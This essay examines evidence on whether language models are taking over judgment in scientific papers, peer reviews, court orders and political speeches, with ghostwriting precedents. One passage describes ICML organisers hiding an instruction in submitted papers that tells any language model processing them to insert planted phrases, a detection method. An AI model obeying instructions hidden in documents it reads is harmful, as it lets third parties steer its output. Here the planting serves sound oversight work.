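This apparent convergence in content may reflect a shared style, because pairs had to pass the similarity screen before the model judged them, and similar wording would help them pass. Two papers that made the same claim in very different words might have failed the screen in 2016 but passed it in 2025 if both had been polished into a similar style. The count could then rise even if scientists repeated one another no more than before. Doron-Arad and Mossel checked that random passages in bioinformatics had not generally moved closer to the threshold, which makes a large effect less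 likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one on passages that were already close to it.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to chatbots. The best-fitting start date is 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, though the largest rise coincided with the rapid adoption of language models. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that these models may have sped up a convergence that had already begun, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

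### Fields that stayed as varied as before

A much larger study found little sign that models have narrowed the range of topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and discipline, it calculated the average Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers, using either all their words or only their technical terms.

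| Discipline | Topic variety, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | Practically flat |
| Computer science | Steady decline that began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021 |
| Health and life sciences | Decline that sharpened after 2022, most of which disappears after removing 105 standard terms |

The flat lines for physics and mathematics are weaker evidence than they look, because Bekkerman and colleagues found the smallest changes in vocabulary after ChatGPT in these disciplines. Researchers there may have used models less, leaving less chance for their content to narrow. Computer science is more informative because its researchers adopted models early and heavily. If many of them had started taking their topics from a few models, the decline should have sped up, but it did not.

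In the health and life sciences, the standard terms came from statements about licensing, data and each author's contribution, which more and more papers include. Bekkerman and colleagues think that similar wording they failed to remove explains the rest of the decline. They may be right, but they chose the terms after seeing the decline and haven't shown that nothing else contributed to it.

These results are compatible with the rise in matching passages, because the average distance over random pairs barely changes when papers each gain a few close matches. A set of 1,000 papers contains 499,500 pairs. If the distance between 100 of those pairs fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the overall average would drop by only 0.00009. Science could keep its range of topics while more papers repeated something from a recent paper on a similar topic.

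We also can't tell from a wide range of topics who interpreted the results. A thousand biologists could each choose their own protein and then let the same model decide how cautiously to describe their results. Their papers would still be far apart on a map of topics. Comparing the claims and reasons in the papers' discussion sections would be a better test of delegation.

### Papers that used a model

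Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared papers that show signs of LLM use with papers that don't, using 69,209 papers in health informatics. The papers they classed as LLM-assisted each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were closer to the centres of those topics. But they also cited more references, on a wider range of topics, than other recent papers.

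The closeness to topic centres could be largely a matter of style. Feng and colleagues trained their classifier on abstracts that a model had rewritten, so it picks out abstracts with a model's style, and embeddings may place these close together partly because they share that style. Liang divided computer science abstracts by how similar they were to their nearest neighbour. By September 2024, the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences was 23.0% in the more similar half and 18.7% in the other. The reason for this difference is also unclear. Models may have made the abstracts alike, or authors in crowded, fast-moving areas may both use models more and write about the same things.

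*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares abstracts by first authors at institutions in countries where English is dominant with abstracts by first authors at institutions elsewhere. The second group's abstracts had been more novel, but the gap narrowed after 2022. If unusual English had made some of them look novel, polishing the language would have narrowed the gap without removing any ideas. The study doesn't measure model use directly, and it doesn't claim that models caused the change or that novelty fell overall.

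Comparisons like these also need to distinguish AI help with writing a paper from AI help with the research. Feng and colleagues limit their argument to writing help, but admit that using models for ideas or analysis makes the distinction less clear. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, made this distinction in its *ACL 2023 Policy on AI Writing Assistance*. It did not require authors to disclose help purely with language, but suggested that they acknowledge a model that had given them new research ideas.

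AI can narrow a field by becoming its subject. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline in computer science to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. In language technology, Miletić and Falk found that 95% of papers on training models from human preferences appeared after ChatGPT's release, after adjusting for the size of the two periods. Researchers who move to these popular topics make the literature less varied even if they write every word themselves.

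### Convergence without a model

Papers can also become more alike because their authors follow the same template. Bekkerman and colleagues report that the share of computer science papers following a standard five-section order rose from 25% to 55% between 2015 and 2025, and that this trend did not change when chatbots arrived.

Even trying to sound human can narrow a text's vocabulary. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took turns editing a news article to make it read more convincingly as human writing, each starting from the previous person's version. The variety of words in the articles fell steadily as the editing went on. If writers in general respond this way to the suspicion that their work is AI-written, vocabulary could shrink even among people who refuse to use a model.

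The clearest case of convergence without a language model is in Miletić and Falk's data. Besides single words, they looked for five-word phrases that became more common in language-technology papers between 2020–2022 and July 2023–December 2024. The largest increases were in fragments such as "names or uniquely identifies individual", which went from 0.1 to about 18 uses per million words, rather than in phrases like "provide valuable insight into the".

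That phrase comes from a question on the Responsible NLP Checklist, a form about research ethics and methods that authors in natural language processing (NLP) have to complete, so chatbots aren't needed to explain it. Miletić and Falk say as much about this phrase, but all 11 of the phrases with the strongest rises match the wording of just two questions on the form, one about the proper use of existing data and the other about information that identifies people.

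The dates also fit. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* introduced the form in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The following year, ACL published authors' answers as appendices to accepted papers, and Miletić and Falk's later period begins with that conference. A completed *ACL 2023 Responsible NLP Checklist* prints each question in full above the authors' answer, so hundreds of papers could contain identical sentences that their authors had not written. At 18 uses per million words, the phrase would occur about 1,900 times in the 17,501 later papers, or roughly once for every nine papers.

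This doesn't undermine Miletić and Falk's main findings about style. "It is important to note" also became about three times as common in the published papers, and much more common when they had a model polish older passages. A checklist doesn't explain these increases. But a researcher who measured only how many phrases the papers shared would have counted wording from an ethics form as convergence.

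The same thing could easily happen again. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that another large conference, EMNLP, would attach the completed forms to its papers, and that later conferences in the same family would do the same. Anyone comparing papers from before and after that change should remove the appendices first.

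## Texts that carry a decision: peer reviews, court documents and official reports

A published paper seldom shows what its author would have concluded without a model. A peer review gives better evidence, because the reviewer has to score the paper and several people usually score the same one. Reviewers' scores should match those of colleagues who write unaided if they use models only to tidy their prose, but should move towards the model's own scores if they let it judge the paper.

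Court rulings and the recommendations in official reports are decisions too. But usually only one judge rules on a case and one team reports to a ministry, so there is no second decision to compare with the first. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from peer reviews.

Even for peer reviews, the comparison needs thousands of texts because human reviewers disagree so much. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.14 between human reviewers' scores for the same papers, in a sample of 60 papers.

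### How many reviews came from a model

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reports the results of running EditLens on all the reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 conference. EditLens classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

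Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. He also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. That is good evidence that few of the 21% were written without AI. But it doesn't show how many were reviewers' own drafts that a model rewrote, and EditLens doesn't reliably distinguish heavily edited text from generated text.

A second detector gives a very different split. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the two on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR papers.

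| Detector | Human | Edited with a model | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Sem-Detect | 34% | 61% | 5% |

Nobody knows how these reviews were actually written, but both detectors find AI involvement in more than half of them, so models' wording is evidently common. A model may have composed anywhere from 5% to 25% of the reviews.

ICLR's policy allows reviewers to use a model to improve a review's grammar and clarity if they disclose it. It treats generating a review from scratch as a potential ethics violation, because the reviewer is responsible for any falsehoods and may have broken confidentiality by giving the model an unpublished paper. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the rule more strictly, as a ban on generating reviews with AI. Under either description, a reviewer who generated a review with AI had a reason to hide it, especially since the senior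 researchers overseeing the process could see reviewers' names.

### Different scores and different criteria

Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 of these reviews. They chose some 9,000 papers that each had one review Pangram classed as entirely human-written and one it classed as entirely AI-written, so that differences between the papers could not explain differences between the reviews.

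The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The study's abstract puts the gap at a full point, but these figures from the body put it at 0.30, or about 7%. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports almost the same averages from Pangram's chart, so the smaller gap is probably right. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, which found a gap of about 0.14 between AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper.

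The reviews also differed in what they praised and criticised, based on a language model's sorting of their comments into categories. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to list it as a strength. They also commented more often on the relevance of the research. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method would still work on larger problems.

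These differences are relative, and some may be small in absolute terms. For example, 17% of human reviews listed clarity as a strength, which implies that 12% or 13% of AI-written ones did. Still, polishing a review should not change its criteria at all. People who call a paper unclear have usually struggled to read it, but a model can easily summarise a badly written paper. If some reviewers read the model's summary instead of the paper, they would have less reason to complain about the writing.

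### Who chose to use a model

Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers "outsourcing the judgement of the paper to AI". If they had used AI only to express their own opinions, he would expect AI-written and human reviews to have the same average score.

That would follow if the same kinds of people wrote both. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, but by different reviewers. Someone reviewing outside her field may be more likely to ask a model for help and less willing to reject a paper she doesn't fully understand. A generous or hurried reviewer might give higher scores with or without a model. The detector also analyzes only the review's text, so it can't show whether the reviewer or the model chose the score.

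It is more informative to compare the scores with those that models give on their own. Baumann and colleagues had two models review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three other models review 50.

| Source of the score | Papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews classed as human | About 9,000 | 4.13 |
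| Reviews classed as AI-written | About 9,000 | 4.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 6.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL | 50 | 7.9 each |

Human reviewers gave the papers in each of the smaller samples an average of 4.3, so the samples weren't unusually good. The models gave much higher scores, even though Baumann and colleagues had told theirs to keep "incredibly high standards".

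If reviewers had copied scores like these, the AI-written reviews would have averaged between 6 and 8. Suppose that a share *s* of the reviewers behind them copied the model's score, and the others scored as people writing unaided did. With Claude's average of 6.1,

4.13 × (1 − *s*) + 6.1 × *s* = 4.43

which gives an *s* of about 15%. With GPT-5.1's average of 7.3, it is about 9%. On this rough calculation, most people who submitted an AI-written review did not simply adopt the model's score.

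Reviewers may still have let the model influence their scores. A reviewer who knows that most papers score below 5 could read a model's 7 as weak praise and enter a 4. Another could ask for a harsh review and accept whatever score came with it. The gap of 0.30 could also arise if the model shifted everyone's score slightly.

A reviewer can also choose the score herself and have a model supply the reasons. She might skim the abstract, decide on a 4, and ask the model for a list of weaknesses to justify it. Unless she checks that list against the paper, she has delegated judgment about the paper's weaknesses, and readers can't tell this from the score.

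The text of the reviews also suggests that people steered the models, or at least used them in varied ways. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 for ICLR reviews classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for all the others, compared with 0.553 for reviews the researchers generated with Claude and 0.646 for those they generated with GPT-5.1. However, real reviewers used many models and prompts, which would make their reviews more varied even if they had added no ideas of their own.

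Scores in AI-written reviews predicted ICLR acceptance less well than scores in human reviews. Baumann and colleagues counted 8,015 papers with both kinds of review. For these papers, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, against 0.710 for the average AI-review score. Part of this gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single one.

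If a reviewer copies a model's score, the damage depends on the model. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5, while Llama and Qwen scored the two groups almost the same.

### Experiments on real reviews

Random assignment can remove the differences between people who choose to use a model and people who don't. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested AI feedback on reviews that people had already written for ICLR 2025. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system of language models could send them private suggestions for making vague comments more specific, correcting misunderstandings or removing rude remarks.

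About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But the suggestions did not significantly affect the average change in scores or the share of papers accepted.

This is good evidence that a model can improve a review without changing its verdict, at least when the reviewer has already reached one. The system never saw the scores, and its designers did not intend it to suggest new ideas.

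Even so, some content came from the system. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on too few kinds of visual task. The system suggested asking how the authors might adapt the method to object detection and what challenges would arise. The reviewer pasted in both questions word for word. The authors then had to answer questions that a model had written, although the objection behind them was the reviewer's.

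*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received more than 24,000 papers. The conference's conservative policy banned all use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but forbade "delegation of judgement and critique". Reviewers under this policy could not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors.

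Some authors accepted either policy, and the organisers randomly switched 10% of their papers to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a separate comparison, the organisers randomly assigned two groups of reviewers to different policies, and the groups scored the same 940 papers almost identically. Reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the permissive policy.

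Allowing reviewers to use models for limited help made almost no difference to the decisions, as we would expect if reviewers used them only for editing. But the experiment controlled only what reviewers were allowed to do, and many ignored the rules. In a sample of the reviews, Pangram classed 59% as human-written for the papers switched to the ban and 37% for the others. The switch therefore kept AI out of only about 22 reviews in every 100.

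That makes an effect as small as ICLR's hard to detect. A gap of 0.30 on ICLR's ten-point scale corresponds to about 0.17 on ICML's shorter one. If AI involvement added 0.17 to the scores of 22% of reviews, the overall average would rise by about 0.04. Given the spread of scores, the experiment's margin of error is about the same size, so ICML's result doesn't rule out a gap like ICLR's, though it makes a much larger effect unlikely.

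The experiment also did not compare delegating a review with writing one, since both policies forbade delegation. That comparison would be hard to run on real papers, because the organisers would have to tell some reviewers to let a model decide.

### What reviewers admit

After the decisions, Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously. Among reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

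| Use under the permissive policy | Share of reviewers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not mentioned |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not mentioned |

The forbidden uses are requests for content or argument, and roughly one reviewer in seven asked a model what was good or bad about a paper. Editing was still the most common use. Of the reviewers who used a model, 73.8% had it edit text they had written, and 66.5% used it to understand the paper.

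A reviewer who asks a model for a paper's weaknesses hasn't delegated judgment if they check the answers, but checking can be a lot of work. In Fichtl and colleagues' test, which also covered papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in a human review. GPT-5's reviews included 46% of the concerns that the researchers rated essential in the human reviews, but only 12% of the minor ones. A reviewer who doesn't know the paper well enough to pick out the few concerns that matter may pass on whatever sounds serious.

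About 84% of reviewers who used a model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. The other 17% gave a weaker answer. One respondent said a model had sometimes influenced them "to change the final judgment".

These figures probably understate delegation. Only about one in 13 people who worked on the conference's reviews answered the survey. Reviewers with the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, and the organisers excluded people they had caught breaking the ban. On the other hand, the survey counts someone who asked a model for weaknesses once the same as someone who did it for every review.

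Language models may also influence the next stage, when *area chairs* weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Of the 160 chairs who answered, 47% had used a language model. Among those who described how, 46% had used it to combine different reviewers' views. Summarizing four reviews requires giving some objections more weight than others, so this use is closer to judgment than polishing is. ICML had given its chairs no specific guidance on this.

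### Planted phrases and invented citations

Surveys depend on what people are willing to admit, but unchecked text can contain evidence of AI use. ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every paper under the conservative policy, telling any language model that processed the file to include two phrases in its answer, randomly chosen from about 170,000. The organisers then searched the reviews for these phrases and examined each match by hand.

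A test flagged around 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and 497 papers by 398 reviewers were rejected as a penalty. The same test flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, but nobody was punished for these because that policy allowed reviewers to give papers to a model.

A planted phrase is better evidence of carelessness than a detector's score, because it shows that a model processed the paper and that the reviewer left some of the model's words in the review sent to the authors. A review without the phrase may still have involved a model, since a careful reviewer would delete an odd phrase and a model might not follow the instruction to include it. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, but the organisers flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews, so most use of models probably doesn't leave a planted phrase behind.

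Invented citations work in much the same way, except that nobody plants them. A language model asked for sources can produce a reference to a paper or court case that doesn't exist, with plausible authors and a date. Anyone who looked it up would find nothing, so if the reference is still in the final text, probably nobody checked it.

In response to complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR said that it would use detectors only to choose texts for closer inspection, and that chairs would need concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before it acted. This policy is fair to a reviewer who wrote her own criticisms and had a model polish them, but it also lets through a reviewer who delegated everything to a model that made no obvious mistakes.

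An invented citation doesn't show how much of the text was delegated. A biologist may have worked out her whole argument and then asked a model for a reference to support one sentence. She failed to check the reference, but the conclusion is still hers. That failure is much more serious if the invented source is the only support for her main claim.

### Court orders and official reports

Errors like these have also appeared in official documents. In 2025, US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI, and the consulting firm Deloitte corrected a report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent sources. The judges and Deloitte had to answer for texts that nobody had checked properly, but these cases do not establish whether anyone had delegated a decision.

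Suppose residents sue a city for closing its library on Sundays. The judge reads both sides' arguments, decides the closure is lawful and asks her clerk to write up the reasons. The clerk has a model draft them, and the draft cites a case that doesn't exist. The judge signs it without checking.

In another version, the clerk gives the model both sides' arguments and asks who should win, and the judge signs the result. The two orders could be identical, including the invented case, and the judge would have to withdraw either one, but a model decided who won only in the second version. The signature doesn't show who decided, because judges have long signed drafts by their clerks. To tell the two versions apart, an investigator would need to know what the judge had decided before anyone used a chatbot, and what the clerk asked it to do.

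If the judge removes the invented case, reconsiders and rules for the residents, the false citation probably mattered. If the ruling stays the same, it is unclear whether the citation mattered. The judge may have had good reasons all along, or she may have looked for new ones to support a ruling she had already announced.

The same applies when a consultant's report keeps its recommendations after its invented sources are removed. The consultants may have based the recommendations on interviews and data they examined themselves, and added the references as decoration. Or they may have kept recommendations that a model generated and found better sources for them. The ministry could ask for the notes and drafts from before the recommendations took shape, and would learn more from those than from a corrected list of references.

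Counting court orders that cite invented cases wouldn't show how common delegation is. A hundred such orders could come from 1,000 that judges signed unread or from 100,000, and the count also depends on how often the losing side looks up the citations. The count could even fall while delegation grew, because a model that searches a legal database and cites only real cases would leave no invented citations, even if judges stopped reading their orders.

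## Ghostwriting and speechwriting as precedents

Politicians, judges and doctors put their names to other people's writing long before language models existed. Often the signer had already decided what to say, but sometimes the drafter also chose the position. Courts and researchers have decades of practice at telling these cases apart, so past ghostwriting is a good test of how much we can infer about a signer's judgment from the text.

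### What a speechwriter has to be told

Suppose a mayor has to tell residents the city will close its library on Sundays. She tells her speechwriter that the savings will pay for late opening on Thursdays, and that she doesn't want to blame the bus company. He drafts a ten-minute speech. She crosses out a joke, complains that in one paragraph he promises more than the budget allows, and sends it back. After the speech, a resident asks what will happen to the job-seekers' club, and she has to answer without a script.

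The speechwriter wrote nearly every word and may have thought of a reason the mayor hadn't. But the mayor set the position beforehand, checked the draft, could have rejected it, and took the questions. In Goffman's terms, she is fully the principal. A lazier mayor might have asked for "something on the library" and read out whatever came back, and the audience might not have noticed.

One objection to speechwriting is that listeners judge a speaker's mind and character by her speech, so a speech written by someone else misleads them. The usual defence is that everybody knows leaders have speechwriters, and takes the speech as a statement of what the leader will answer for. This works well for a president, but less well for an ordinary member of parliament, whom voters expect to write her own speeches. It also works less well when the speechwriter supplies the speaker's convictions as well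 as her words, since residents who don't mind that an aide wrote the mayor's jokes would probably mind if the aide also formed her opinion.

Disclosure rules for AI are stricter than the customs for human help. Nobody expects a minister to name the aide who wrote her speech, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026).

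### Speeches that a model drafted

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the British MP Luke Evans read the House of Commons a speech about the country's resilience that included a quotation attributed to Winston Churchill. Another member asked whether he had written it himself. According to Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), Evans replied that ChatGPT had put it together, and that members might have heard such a speech in the House anyway.

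Few politicians have been as open since. In September 2026, The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* reported that the Pangram detector attributed one in ten words in British parliamentary debates to AI, up from almost none in 2024. Pangram flagged speeches by Australian and Canadian MPs at three times the British rate. More than half of British MPs barely used AI for speeches, but those who used it tended to use it a lot.

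In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran the same detector on 600 extracts from debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. It flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT's release and 43 of the 300 from afterwards. The share flagged was 1% in the extracts from 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election.

Suvanto and colleagues studied written texts, not speeches, though some news reports confused the two. They trained their own classifier and ran it on 4,209 written statements to the British parliament and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals by members of parliament. The table shows how many texts the classifier flagged as a whole and how many contained at least one flagged paragraph.

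| Texts | Period | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| British statements | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| British statements | January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earlier rows predate ChatGPT, so they show roughly how often the classifier is wrong. The increases are much larger than that error rate. None of the texts disclosed the use of a model.

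These figures are good evidence that models now draft political texts, but poor evidence of whose positions the texts contain. To produce AI text for training their classifier, Suvanto and colleagues had a model summarise human-written statements and motions, then had a model write full texts from the summaries. They chose this method because a politician would realistically start from a short list of key points. The classifier therefore learnt to recognise texts that a model had written from someone else's points, as the mayor's speechwriter did. Pangram also flags most texts that a model writes from a person's full outline.

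Parliamentary writing also involves several people. Officials often draft the written statements that British ministers issue, so a model's paragraph may have replaced an official's words rather than a minister's. An MP who denies using AI may be telling the truth about herself but not know whether her assistant uses it. Steve Yemm, a Labour MP who is unusually open about AI use, told The Economist that his "office" uses AI tools for tasks that include preparing speeches. In cases like this, staff may be using the model to draft what they would otherwise write for the politician themselves.

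Asking a model for advice might leave no trace in any speech. According to Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*, Sweden's prime minister Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025 that he regularly used chatbots for a "second opinion" on political questions. That kind of help is closer to decision-making than most speechwriting is.

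### Counting a judge's small words

Each US Supreme Court justice can employ four law clerks, recent graduates who usually stay for a year. In *Judicial Ghostwriting*, Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) tried to find out how much of the justices' writing the clerks do. They counted how often 63 function words, such as "the", "also" and "which", appear in the Court's majority opinions. People use these words at much the same rate whatever the subject, so a justice who writes alone should use them fairly consistently. If several clerks write for her, and new ones arrive every year, the rates should vary more.

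For each word in each opinion, Rosenthal and Yoon compared the actual count, *c*, with the count *e* that they would expect if the justice used the word at the same rate in every opinion. They combined these comparisons into a variability score:

*V* = Σ (*c* − *e*)²/*e* ÷ [63 × (number of opinions − 1)]

The sum covers every function word in every opinion, plus one entry per opinion for all its other words. If "which" makes up 1% of a justice's words, a 3,000-word opinion should contain it 30 times. If the opinion contains it 45 times instead, that adds (45 − 30)²/30 = 7.5 to the sum. A justice whose word counts varied only by chance would score about 1.

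All the justices scored well above 1. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand and gave his clerks minor tasks, had the lowest score, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest of the recent justices, 3.85. Scores were fairly stable until 1950 and then rose, which fits historians' accounts of when clerks began drafting. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions. Richard Posner got 2.60 and Frank Easterbrook 2.42, both lower than any justice then on the Court.

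Some scores don't fit the justices' reported drafting habits. William Rehnquist said that his clerks did "the first draft of almost all cases", but he scored only 3.01. Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens, who had a reputation for drafting their own opinions, scored higher, at 3.08 and 3.30. Rosenthal and Yoon call their evidence circumstantial, because some people's style varies naturally, some justices edit heavily, and some clerks are good mimics. According to a clerk who served with Posner, Justice William Brennan let them both draft opinions because they could imitate his style.

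A more basic problem is that longer opinions raise a justice's score even when her habits stay the same. Suppose she uses "which" for 1% of her words in half her opinions and 1.2% in the other half. In 1,000-word opinions, that means about 10 or 12 uses where the formula expects 11, which adds 1²/11, or 0.09, to the sum for each opinion. In 4,000-word opinions, it means 40 or 48 uses where the formula expects 44, which adds 4²/44, or 0.36.

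The part of the score above 1 can therefore grow roughly in proportion to length. Between the Court of 1910–21 and that of 2005–09, the average opinion grew 108%, from 2,051 words to 4,261, while the part of the score above 1 grew 56%, from 1.66 to 2.59. Longer opinions could account for the whole rise. Length could also explain the low scores of Posner and Easterbrook, whose opinions averaged 2,714 and 2,400 words. Dissents are usually shorter than majority opinions, which could explain why three justices scored lower in their dissents, a result that puzzled Rosenthal and Yoon. The historians' accounts and the testimony of former clerks are much better evidence than these scores that justices delegated more of their drafting.

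Even a perfect score would only show who wrote the words. The justices vote on a case before one of them is assigned the opinion, so a clerk's draft normally follows a decision the clerk did not make. Dan Rockmore, who worked on a later study of the same kind, told Dartmouth (2015) that the study dealt with "the court's role as an author rather than as a legal decision-maker".

Clerks may influence decisions more through work that never appears in an opinion. The Court receives more than 7,000 petitions a year and fully considers only 60 to 80 cases. Since 1972, most justices have divided the petitions among their chambers, where clerks largely make the first assessment of which deserve a hearing. Counting function words in opinions would not show when the Court turned down a petition because a clerk misjudged it.

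The early vote doesn't completely settle who did the thinking, either, because later courts rely on the reasons in an opinion more than on who won. Rehnquist, who defended the use of clerks, said a justice must keep control of the explanation as well as the outcome. Posner went further, arguing that "only the effort to articulate a decision exposes the weak joints in the analysis". If he is right, a justice who votes and leaves the reasons to a clerk misses her best chance to find out that she voted the wrong way. The same would apply to a manager who makes a decision and has a model explain it.

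### Judges who copied the winning side

One side's lawyer is a riskier ghostwriter for a judge than a clerk is, because the lawyer wants his client to win. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a US Supreme Court case, a woman had sued a city in North Carolina for refusing her a management job because of her sex. After the trial, the judge ruled for her in a short memorandum that gave his main findings. He asked her lawyers to write these up in detail and let the city object to their draft. His final findings differed considerably from the draft.

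The appeals court thought that the lawyers' part in the drafting justified close scrutiny of the case. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) records that the court had condemned the practice many times before. In one of those earlier cases, available on Justia, a judge had adopted 24 pages from the winning side with trivial changes to three of them.

The Supreme Court also disapproved of wholesale copying, but held that findings count as the judge's own even if he adopts them word for word. An appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The Court saw no reason to doubt that these findings were the judge's considered conclusions, because he had provided the framework before the lawyers wrote anything, the city had been able to respond, and he had changed the draft.

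The judge in the Canadian case copied far more. He held a hospital and several of its staff liable for a baby's brain injury at birth. Only 47 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons were in his own words, and he took most of the rest from the family's written submissions without saying so. Two of the three appeal judges called the copying "cogent evidence" against the usual presumption that a judge has acted impartially, and ordered a new trial, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013).

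The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) reversed that decision. The complaining party must show that a reasonable, informed person would conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. The Court discouraged extensive copying without attribution, but held that copying alone doesn't meet this test. According to a University of Hong Kong summary, the judge had rejected some of the family's submissions and decided some issues in his own words.

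The Court then examined the case itself and found only one of the defendants liable, as Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports. A judge can reach his own conclusions and still get several wrong, so mistakes in a text are weak evidence that its author delegated the judgment.

Both courts started by presuming that the judge had done his job. That is sensible when a losing party wants a new trial, but it isn't evidence of how often judges copy without thinking. The evidence in the American case is also stronger, because the judge's memorandum from before the lawyers started writing shows what he thought without their draft in front of him. In the other case, the judge had probably read the submissions he rejected, but he may still have copied the others because they were available.

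A detector that recognised the writing of the family's lawyers would have attributed about 87% of the Canadian judgment to them. The courts instead asked what the judge had decided beforehand, what he had rejected and whether he had heard the other side. The same questions would apply to a court order that a clerk drafted with a chatbot.

### Articles that doctors signed

Medical ghostwriting provides the clearest cases of people signing conclusions that someone else chose. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) examined about 1,500 documents released in lawsuits over hormone therapy for menopause. The drug company Wyeth had used dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries to play down the risk of breast cancer, defend unsupported claims of heart benefits, and promote the drugs for unproven uses such as preventing dementia and wrinkles. These articles appeared in journals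 under other people's names.

Wyeth hired a company called DesignWrite to outline and draft articles between 1998 and 2005, and leading physicians then became their "authors", according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Unlike the mayor, who decided what to say and found somebody to write it, these physicians signed articles whose message Wyeth had chosen.

The writers' instructions covered much more than style. *Medical Ghost-Writing* describes one writer who received an outline, references and a list of phrases that the drug company had approved, and another whom a company told what to emphasize and what to play down. In these cases, the signer got help with the content and argument, and often with the conclusion too.

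A ghostwritten article's conclusion could contradict its evidence. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US government allegations about several drugs. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the plea agreement described a ghostwritten article claiming that the antidepressant Paxil was safe and effective for depressed adolescents. The underlying study had failed to show that the drug worked on either the primary or the secondary measures.

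Some academics write every word themselves but let a company supply the statistical analysis or "editorial assistance", a practice that *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* calls "ghost-management". A test of writing style would not detect the company's help. "Editorial assistance" can also include help with content, so readers should be cautious about disclosures that mention only editing.

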